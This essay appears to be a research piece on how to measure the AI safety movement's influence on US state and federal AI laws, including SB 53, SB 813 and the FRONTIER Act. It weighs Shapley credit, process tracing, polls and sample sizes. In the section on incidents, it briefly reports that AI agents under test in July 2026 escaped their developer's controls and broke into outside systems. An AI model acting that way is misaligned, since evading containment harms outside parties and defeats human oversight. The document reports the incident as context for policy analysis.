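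A funder deciding whether to keep paying for a campaign needs the influence column, which shows that the law depended on the grant in the second row but not in the first. The Shapley value is one half in both rows, so it's a poor guide to that decision. It is more useful for adding up claims of credit, because Shapley values always sum to the whole result. In the second row, the movement and Anthropic could each truthfully say that the law would have failed without them, and adding those claims together would count one law twice.

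The shares also depend on how the researcher counts the allies. If the movement and one other ally would each have been enough alone, each gets half the credit. If the researcher instead counts Encode and another safety group in the movement as two separate allies, each of the three allies gets a third. The movement's share rises to two thirds, although nothing about the campaign has changed. The researcher also has to guess what every combination of allies would have achieved, and the number of combinations grows from eight with three allies to 1,024 with ten.

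The zero in the first row also depends on hindsight. A funder who gives money a year before the vote doesn't know whether Anthropic will keep supporting the bill. If there is an 80% chance that the company's support would be enough by itself, the movement's expected influence is 0.2. Funding the movement as a second sufficient ally can therefore be worthwhile even if its support turns out to be unnecessary.

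### Where safety groups and companies disagreed

Real disputes are the best evidence of how far the movement depends on its corporate allies. The table lists five disputes. "Mixed" means that a company supported the aim but had reservations.

| Dispute | Safety groups | Anthropic | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tougher penalties and enforcement in SB 1047, 2024 | For | Against | Against | Legislature softened them |
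| Signing SB 1047, 2024 | For | Mixed | Against | Newsom vetoed it |
| Signing SB 53, 2025 | For | For | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead | Newsom signed it |
| Letting states keep their AI laws, 2025–26 | For | Mixed | Prefers national rules | States have kept them so far |
| Yearly independent audits in Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | For | For | For | Legislature passed them |

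Safety groups suffered their clearest defeat in the first dispute. TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature* reports that legislators replaced criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the attorney general's powers. Wiener publicly thanked Anthropic for helping to refine the bill. But OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce, and Representatives Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren had also criticised it, so Anthropic's influence on the amendments is as hard to isolate as the movement's usually is.

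OpenAI's position on SB 53 is harder to code than the table suggests. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the company among the bill's opponents. aggregoctt's *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a copy of a press report, says that OpenAI did not mention the bill in its letter to Newsom but argued that companies meeting federal or European standards should count as complying with state rules. A researcher who used only the first source would record the bill's passage as a defeat for OpenAI, but the letter suggests that the company could accept state rules that added nothing to federal or European standards.

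Safety groups got SB 53 signed but lost several of its provisions. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and kept developers' assessments of the models they use internally from the public. The San Francisco Public Press describes another concession, which limited some incident reports to events that caused injury or death. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project told the newspaper that the theft of a model's weights could make a catastrophe possible, so a rule that requires an injury may not cover the theft.

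CalMatters reports, citing Encode, that the governor's office helped to shape the final amendments. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and his office had its own reasons to avoid a second fight. Anthropic endorsed the weakened bill, but it may simply have accepted changes that others made.

Sneha Revanur, Encode's founder, says that safety advocates negotiated the clause that extends the bill to models companies use internally. The movement's own influence is easier to detect in this clause than in the vote on the whole bill, because few voters have an opinion about internal deployment. Her claim is self-interested, so researchers would need drafts and emails from the negotiations to establish who first asked for the clause and what position Anthropic took.

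### Audits and a moving ally

The history of independent audit requirements fits the idea that safety groups need the companies' support to pass laws. SB 1047, which required audits, failed after OpenAI opposed it. An earlier version of SB 53 also required them, but the final law did not. Illinois legislators then passed SB 315, a bill requiring yearly audits that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

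Companies can change their positions, and safety groups may be part of the reason. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) traces Anthropic's position on testing. In March 2024 the company expected that the law would eventually require some form of outside testing, but said that the right standards were not yet obvious. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that failed.

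The movement was demanding audits in SB 1047 well before Amodei's essay, so its claim to have influenced him passes a hoop test. But advances in AI could also explain his position. Systems had become much more capable, and he said that risks which had once been abstract were now "clearly here". Anthropic also shares staff, funders and friendships with the movement, so influence could have run either way. If safety advocates did help to change the company's position, they deserve some of the credit for what Anthropic later achieved.

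OpenAI and Anthropic did disagree over a different Illinois bill, SB 3444. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill, under which frontier developers would not have been liable for deaths or serious injuries to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage, even if chemical, biological or nuclear weapons caused the harm. Anthropic opposed it as "a get-out-of-jail-free card". Liability is one of the safety movement's usual demands, so Anthropic and the movement were allies here as well, and the dispute provides little evidence about which of them legislators listened to.

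### SB 813, where the movement itself was divided

California's SB 813 began as a proposal from Fathom, which Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) calls an AI safety nonprofit. Under the proposal, private bodies would certify AI systems, and certified companies would gain legal protection. Legislators changed both provisions before Newsom signed the bill in September 2026.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over harm | Who sets the criteria |
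|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct | Private certifiers approved by the attorney general |
| May 2025 | Certification creates a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person can rebut | Private certifiers |
| July 2026, as the committee proposed to amend it | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | A seven-member state commission |
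| September 2026, as signed | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | An existing state agency |

The first two rows come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) and the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, rarely agree, but both opposed the original version of the bill. Fathom therefore lost the clause that would have given companies the strongest reason to seek certification.

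By July 2026, Encode and Secure AI Project supported the bill on condition that legislators amended it. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some members of the commission, and the bill's author agreed to give the Assembly Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each. This concession is unusually well documented, but the law that GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces contains no commission. A researcher who looked only at the concession would wrongly record a success for Encode.

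The Chamber of Commerce had objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law is closer to the Chamber's position on this point because it has the state agency convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It also expressly leaves audits optional for developers, which is easy to miss in reports such as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted this one by 37 to 0.

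SB 813 helps separate the influence of safety groups from that of trade associations, but not from that of Anthropic or OpenAI, since neither company appears among the supporters and opponents registered in July. In none of these disputes did safety groups clearly defeat both companies at once. With so few cases, this may reflect what governors were willing to sign more than what the companies could block.

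### What voters said, and to which question

Polls find wide public concern about AI, but the questions are much broader than the provisions that legislators argue over.

| Poll | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much of a factor AI and data centres were in the vote for Congress | 56% said crucial or major |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two thirds said more harm |
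| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both | 50% said more concerned |

The first question combines two subjects, so a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills would give the same answer as a voter afraid of losing control of AI. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, which suggests that the first kind of voter was common. None of the three questions mentions audits, liability or preemption. Public opinion is therefore a much better explanation for why members of Congress want to be seen acting on AI than for the threshold at which a company needs an auditor.

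In a 2018 article, *With a Little Help From the People?*, Anne Rasmussen, Lars Kai Mäder and Stefanie Reher studied 50 policy issues in five West European countries. They found that advocates were generally more likely to get what they wanted when the public agreed with them, though the advantage varied with the circumstances. In a 2019 study of EU legislation, Iskander De Bruycker and Jan Beyers reported that public campaigning works better for groups whose position is already popular.

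In *Data Diplomacy*, a master's thesis on the EU's Data Act, Lubinski (2024) likewise found that groups succeeded when they agreed with the public, and that money and the amount of information they supplied mattered less. The thesis covers a small selection of groups and one law, so it adds little to the evidence from the larger studies. The European results may not apply in Washington, since Gilens and Page found that average American citizens had almost no independent effect on policy.

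Even if groups with popular positions succeed more often, they may only have been lucky in Barry's sense, unless they made those positions popular themselves. Whether the AI safety movement did this matters more than any dispute over a clause.

### Whether advocates moved opinion or followed it

Pew first asked its question in 2021, when 37% were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and stayed at about half through 2025. The one large rise came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In those same months, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and newspapers reported it widely.

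Timing can't separate the letter's effect on concern from the chatbot's. The years 2024 and 2025 are more informative, because the movement's organisations grew and fought for SB 1047 and SB 53 while general concern hardly changed. Ordinary advocacy is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on the national level of concern. It may still have had effects that Pew's question would miss, such as changing what people were concerned about or keeping concern from fading.

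Election advertising offers a better test. American television stations serve fixed areas, and the border between two of them can run through otherwise similar towns. A researcher could survey people on both sides of a border where only one side saw Public First's advertisements, and ask about audits and federal preemption as well as AI in general. If opinion differed between the two sides, and had not differed before the advertisements ran, the advertisements probably caused the difference. They often praised a candidate without mentioning AI, so the researcher would need to read the scripts before choosing the places.

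### Incidents that push in the same direction

An event that alarms everyone at once is the hardest influence to separate from the movement's own. In July 2026, AI agents under test escaped their developer's controls and broke into outside systems. NDTV Profit reported that concern about AI grew over the year amid a series of AI-enabled hacks. Advocates had warned of such events, voters heard about them, and companies had to respond to them, so all three groups could have contributed to a law that followed.

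The July incident can't be the reason that SB 315 and the federal discussion draft included audits, because both came earlier. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 by the end of May, and the discussion draft of 4 June already required large developers to have a licensed outside body check their compliance. The incident may have contributed to later provisions, such as the narrower preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act, but that bill appeared in the same week as the news, which left its drafters little time to react. SB 813 became weaker after July, so the incident did not push every bill towards stricter rules.

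Advocates may also have the most influence when something goes wrong. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that groups keep solutions ready and attach them to problems when a "policy window" opens. The hypothetical probabilities below illustrate how this affects measurement.

| Chance that a state passes a frontier AI law | No advocates with a bill ready | Advocates with a bill ready |
|---|---|---|
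| No major incident | 5% | 10% |
| Major incident | 20% | 50% |

The advocates raise the law's chance of passing by five percentage points in a quiet year and by 30 in a year with an incident. A critic who credits the incident for the law and an advocate who credits the prepared bill are both right, because the law needed both to have an even chance of passing. If the chance of an incident in any year is 40%, the advocates' expected influence is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 percentage points. A funder deciding in advance should use this figure, since nobody can choose to fund only the years with incidents.

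Researchers could estimate the real numbers by comparing states, which all experience the same national incident. They would need to know which states had a bill ready before July 2026. Safety groups choose states with willing legislators, so the comparison would have to control for how many AI bills each state had previously passed.

### Whether safety rules serve the largest companies

If safety rules help the leading AI companies, victories credited to the movement might reflect the companies' influence instead. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and critics apply this argument to frontier AI.

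The best evidence that SB 53 suited large AI companies comes from its supporters. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill turned the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law to "establish a level playing field". Companies that already do what a law requires have little to change, while their rivals have to catch up. KQED made a similar point in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

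Compliance also has fixed costs. Suppose a framework, its reports and an auditor cost $5 million a year (an invented figure). A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.025%. The pre-release tests that Amodei wants would probably widen this gap, and the smaller company might also lose sales while it waited for approval.

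The case against begins with the revenue and spending thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Startups pay little or nothing, and the few companies just above the thresholds are at a disadvantage.

The companies' behaviour doesn't fit the theory well either. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have burdened smaller rivals more than SB 53 does. Trade associations that represent large technology companies opposed SB 53 or demanded changes. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in challengers, objected to state AI bills, as the theory predicts, but so did companies that it predicts would support them.

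OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for SB 315 fits the theory better. But both companies already had to follow California's rules, and a similar law in Illinois cost them less than a different one would have. They may have preferred uniform rules without expecting an advantage over their rivals.

A stronger test of the theory is to look for provisions that help the leading companies but do nothing for safety, and ask who wanted them. The liability shield in Illinois comes closest, and OpenAI supported it. The most awkward example for the movement is the first version of SB 813, which would have given certified companies immunity. The safety nonprofit Fathom sponsored the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom hoped to become one of the certifiers. But the Chamber of Commerce, whose members might have used that immunity, opposed the bill.

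## Choosing a method for a small, well-connected movement

The fight over SB 813 is informative only because committee analyses recorded who asked for which clause, and when. Reading a bill's history that closely is called process tracing. Several features of the AI safety movement favor this method, though less strongly than they first appear to. The movement has taken part in few decisions, does much of its work through insiders, and usually shares its position with stronger allies. The people who know how much it mattered also have reasons to misreport.

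### How far the case for process tracing holds

Researchers who have only a few decisions to study can't rely on averages, but they can examine each decision closely. Dür says they will probably know nearly all the factors behind it, and can weigh rival explanations before crediting a group with influence. They can't learn how typical the decision was, though. Dür thinks pooling many such studies doesn't help, because researchers tend to pick unusually contentious decisions.

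There may also be more decisions to study beyond the big federal fights. CCIA, the technology trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast. But few of those laws besides SB 53 dealt with catastrophic risk.

Safety groups brief staff, suggest wording and train fellows. This insider work is a good reason to use interviews, because a researcher can ask staff members follow-up questions about it. But informal work also leaves the fewest records. Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence, because a researcher who insists on evidence for every link in the causal chain may conclude from a missing document that there was no influence. Surveys do not require such documents, so the movement's reliance on insiders is at least as good a reason to use surveys as to use interviews.

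Shared positions are the strongest reason to use process tracing. Allies who want the same clause get the same preference attainment score, so only the dates and wording of their requests can distinguish their influence. Process tracing can use those differences, but it can't divide the credit when the allies signed the same letter or when either one's advocacy would have been enough alone.

Documents written before a decision are harder to slant than memories of it, but process tracing often has to rely on interviews too. Self-interest can also bias accounts in different directions. Dür reports that in EU trade policy, nongovernmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of nongovernmental organisations.

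Preference attainment avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on anyone's account of who had influence. It compares a group's demands with the text of the law, so a director's exaggeration in an interview doesn't affect the score. Two researchers using the same law and the same list of demands should reach similar scores, and another can repeat the exercise in five years, which is hard to do with a case study. Scores also show how much a group got, whereas process tracing usually shows only whether it had influence.

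Surveys can draw on information that a researcher may never find. A legislative aide who rates a group can take account of a friendship, an election threat or a conversation in a corridor. Surveys are also the cheapest method. But respondents report perceptions, and Dür notes that experts may repeat accepted beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

Of the three methods, only tracing can test whether a particular request changed a particular clause, so causal claims should rest mainly on it. Scores and surveys are better for choosing which clauses to trace.

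### What 15 decisions can show

Suppose a researcher scores 15 decisions and the movement gets its way on about half of them. This is a realistic number, and one of the EU studies that Dür reviews used 15 proposals. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.25

so the data fit a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 75%. To tell a 60% success rate from 50%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researcher needs

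n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194 decisions

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With 15 decisions, the movement would have to win at least 12 before the researcher could rule out a 50% win rate. If its true rate were 60%, it would do so only about 9% of the time. Eight contested decisions came up in the two years to July 2026. At that pace, collecting 194 would take nearly 50 years.

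Campaigns for change usually fail, so the right benchmark for the movement's success rate without lobbying might be 20% rather than 50%. Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 20% one would still take about 137 decisions. The result would show only that the movement does better than the benchmark, and its allies could be the reason.

Counting provisions instead of laws looks like a way out. Dür himself once divided the EU's position in world trade negotiations into 19 aspects and checked how many matched what business wanted. Fifteen laws with seven provisions each would give 105 results. But one sponsor and one governor often settle a bill's provisions together, in a single bargain, so a win on incident reporting makes a win on published safety plans more likely. The usual correction is

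effective number = k × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where k is the number of laws, m is the number of provisions in each, and ρ measures how closely results within a law move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| ρ | Effective number of decisions | Margin of error around 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | ±10 points |
| 0.1 | 66 | ±12 points |
| 0.3 | 38 | ±16 points |
| 0.5 | 26 | ±19 points |
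| 1 | 15 | ±25 points |

Nobody has measured ρ for AI laws, but 0.3 to 0.5 seems plausible. If ρ is 0.5, 15 laws are equivalent to at most 30 independent decisions, however many provisions the researcher lists. At the same ρ, reaching 194 independent decisions with seven provisions per law would take 111 laws.

The laws are also not independent of one another. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that parts of the June draft of the federal bill were "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53, and that the New York and Illinois transparency rules are substantially identical to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds the same core requirements across state and international laws. A safety-plan requirement that appears in four American texts is therefore closer to one decision than to four. The copying may be a large part of the movement's influence, since a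 clause it won in California reached the federal draft, but a researcher should count that success once and trace how it spread.

Comparing the provisions of a bill is more useful than adding them up. They all face the same sponsors, voters and news events, so if the movement does well on the provisions its allies also want and badly on the rest, these conditions can't explain the difference.

### Advice from political scientists and evaluators

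Dür recommends combining methods because process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it. Using both is sensible, but averaging their results is not, because nobody knows how large either error is. A group with a high preference attainment score and no traceable contribution may have hidden influence or none.

The most systematic combination he describes is the EAR instrument, which Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren published in 1999. It combines a group's view of its own influence (ego), other key players' view of that influence (alter) and the researcher's own process tracing. He and Dirk De Bièvre also paired a survey with process tracing to study nongovernmental organisations in EU trade policy.

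Dür also notes that each extra method takes time, so the researcher will cover fewer cases, and he leaves open what to do when the methods disagree. One solution is to decide beforehand what each method will be used for. Dated documents can establish which request came first, staff can say whether they used a group's analysis, and the score can show whether the final text moved towards the group's position. If a researcher decides which method to trust only after seeing the results, readers will reasonably suspect that the choice was made to suit the conclusion.

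Foundations that pay for advocacy usually hire evaluators, and the evaluators often use a looser standard than political scientists do. John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis around 2001 for programmes that can't have a control group. It has six steps:

1. Set out the question of cause and effect.
2. Write down the theory of change, meaning the steps by which the work should lead to the result, and the risks to it.
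3. Gather the existing evidence for each step.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" and look for its weak points.
5. Collect more evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story.

If the steps happened as expected and other explanations don't account for the result, the evaluator concludes that the programme contributed to it. For a safety group, the steps might be a memo to a staff member, then a draft clause, and finally a law.

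Contribution analysis suits cases in which several allies each did enough to produce the outcome alone, because a group can count as a contributor even when removing it would have changed nothing. But "contributed" can describe a group that saved an aide an afternoon's work as well as one without which the bill would have died. The evaluator also starts from the group's own account of how its work succeeds, and is often paid by the group's funder, so rival explanations are likely to get less attention than they need.

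Michael Quinn Patton described a stricter version in 2008. His team evaluated a foundation-funded campaign to influence a U.S. Supreme Court decision. They listed other possible causes of the decision, tried to eliminate them, and concluded that the campaign had contributed significantly. That is a weaker claim than influence in Dahl's sense, since the Court might have ruled the same way without the campaign.

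Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in 2011 that evaluating advocacy is a craft that depends on judgment, and that funders should assess an organisation's long-term capacity instead of scoring single campaigns. According to Animal Ask, Frank Baumgartner takes a related view and has compared the study of lobbying to climate science, which can explain how a system behaves without predicting a particular day's weather. Both views are reasonable for a funder that can wait decades, but they are riskier for a small field, where the people with the best judgment about a group have often worked with it or share its funder.

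### A combined design

The order of the steps matters because each limits what a researcher can get away with in the next.

1. **Fix positions and predictions in public before the decision.** The researcher publishes each group's ranked demands, the positions of companies and other allies, and forecasts of the outcome with and without the group's lobbying. A group won't want opponents to know the least it would accept, so it could lodge that with a university archive until the vote.
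2. **Score the result.** Two coders compare the final text with the published demands, clause by clause, and report where they disagree.
3. **Survey staff.** This should happen before the results of any tracing come out, so that staff don't repeat what they have read.
4. **Trace the clauses on which the movement and its allies differ.** The researcher should also trace one or two clauses on which they agreed, to check that the method doesn't find safety groups' influence everywhere.

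The public record also helps researchers detect when groups adjust their demands to match whatever is proposed. Bullock wrote that if the June draft had overridden only the state laws that its own federal duties replaced, most of the AI safety community would probably have supported the bill or become neutral. Trahan's November outline would go further and let stricter state laws survive. A group that was ready to accept the smaller concession can't fairly claim that the larger one fulfilled its original demand.

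### Trying the design on the FRONTIER Act

The seven weeks between the June draft and the July bill can serve as a trial run, though nobody fixed the demands in advance. Bullock mainly asked for narrower preemption, protection for employees who report serious dangers that break no law, and a clear way to penalise developers whose precautions prove inadequate.

| Request | July bill | Points |
|---|---|---|
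| Narrower preemption | Covers three functions instead of all regulation of AI development | 2 |
| Stronger whistleblower protection | The draft's whistleblower section disappeared | 0 |
| Enforcement after bad audits | Auditors must refer imminent catastrophic risks to the Commerce Secretary, but the official summary lists no general duty to fix lesser failings | 1 |

The one clear success was also the request with the most support from others. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Six days later, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). The following week, more than 130 civil society groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft, according to Radio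 Free's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

Safety groups had also acted early. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their objections on the day the draft was released and reported that ARI had begun advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, earlier that week. ARI therefore passes the hoop test, as do all the others.

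Fewer others supported whistleblower protection, although OpenAI's June blueprint for a national law included it, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It may have been left out because the sponsors introduced only the parts of the draft that dealt with the Commerce Department. Even so, the pattern fits a movement that succeeds when many others want the same thing, but three requests are far too few to establish that.

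The trial run also showed two mistakes coders could make. The first is to give scope and duration a single score. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, but ARI says the July bill's has no end date, so the clause became both narrower and permanent. The second is to take the duration from news reports. As late as December, Keith reported a state legislator's criticism of a three-year provision in the bill, so a coder could easily copy the older number.

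Dates also help show whether advocacy could have influenced a bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute for AI Policy, celebrates the closing of a loophole that would have let a developer with no revenue escape the rules. But the institute had published its complaint only two days before the bill appeared, so unless it had raised the point privately, the match between the complaint and the bill was a coincidence.

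The institute's later requests are much better evidence, because they came before any revised text. It wants the bill to:

- end preemption if a court strikes down the federal duties
- define "loss of control" so that it covers escapes from a test environment
- require rules on what an incident report must contain
- put every frontier developer on the public registry
- let regulators lower the computing threshold, which they can now only raise

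Few voters will ever hear of these points, and a company would have little reason to ask for most of them, so they are more useful for detecting influence than the famous clauses.

Before Trahan releases the full text of her new version, a researcher should save the June draft, the July bill and the November outline, and record who wants what.

| Clause | Who in the movement wants it | Who else wants it | What its adoption would show |
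|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter state laws survive | ARI | House Democrats' AI commission, many civil society groups | Little |
| Whistleblower protection | ARI, Bullock, Canary Institute | OpenAI | Little |
| State laws stay until federal rules are ready | ARI, AVERI | Probably some of the same civil society groups | Something |
| The five technical points | Canary Institute | Nobody prominent so far, but the researcher should check | A good deal |

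OpenAI and CCIA are the main dissenters on state laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI will keep supporting state bills until Congress acts, but in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI looks forward to a single national regime. If the final text preserves stricter state laws, OpenAI will have lost on that point, but not necessarily because of safety groups, since a Democratic House had its own reasons to protect state laws.

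Bayes' rule shows how much each result should count, here using invented probabilities. Suppose the researcher initially thinks there is a 0.3 probability that safety groups can change the bill's text by themselves. The probability that stricter state laws survive is perhaps 0.9 if the groups can do this and 0.7 if they can't, so seeing that clause raises the researcher's estimate only to 0.36. For any one of the technical points, the probabilities of it appearing in the text might be 0.3 and 0.03. Finding it would raise the estimate from 0.3 to 0.81, and not finding it would lower the estimate to 0.24.

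If none of the five appeared, the belief would fall to about 0.08, but only if the five were independent. A busy aide may have accepted or ignored the whole list they come from, so the belief should change less, whether it rises or falls. An aide could also spot the same drafting faults without help. Researchers should therefore use the survey and the tracing to find out where the wording came from, starting with the staff who produced the new draft.

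Evidence against influence would include a final text that restored a full override of state laws after technology companies lobbied, staff who could not name a safety group whose analysis they had used, or sponsors who took up the movement's requests only after Anthropic had made the same ones. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic's chief executive had called in June for outside tests of automated AI research, so the movement would need earlier documents of its own to claim credit for that clause.

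The researcher should score influence on the bill's wording and on its passage separately, because success on one may harm the other. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, has not agreed to the new preemption clause. If safety groups helped to secure the clause and the bill then failed for lack of Republican votes, their influence would be positive on the wording but negative on passage.

The most likely result in 2027 may be that nothing passes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the July bill after its referral to two House committees. Failure would be weak evidence about influence because the bill faces so many obstacles. The researcher should write that down now too, before either side can present a failure as proof.
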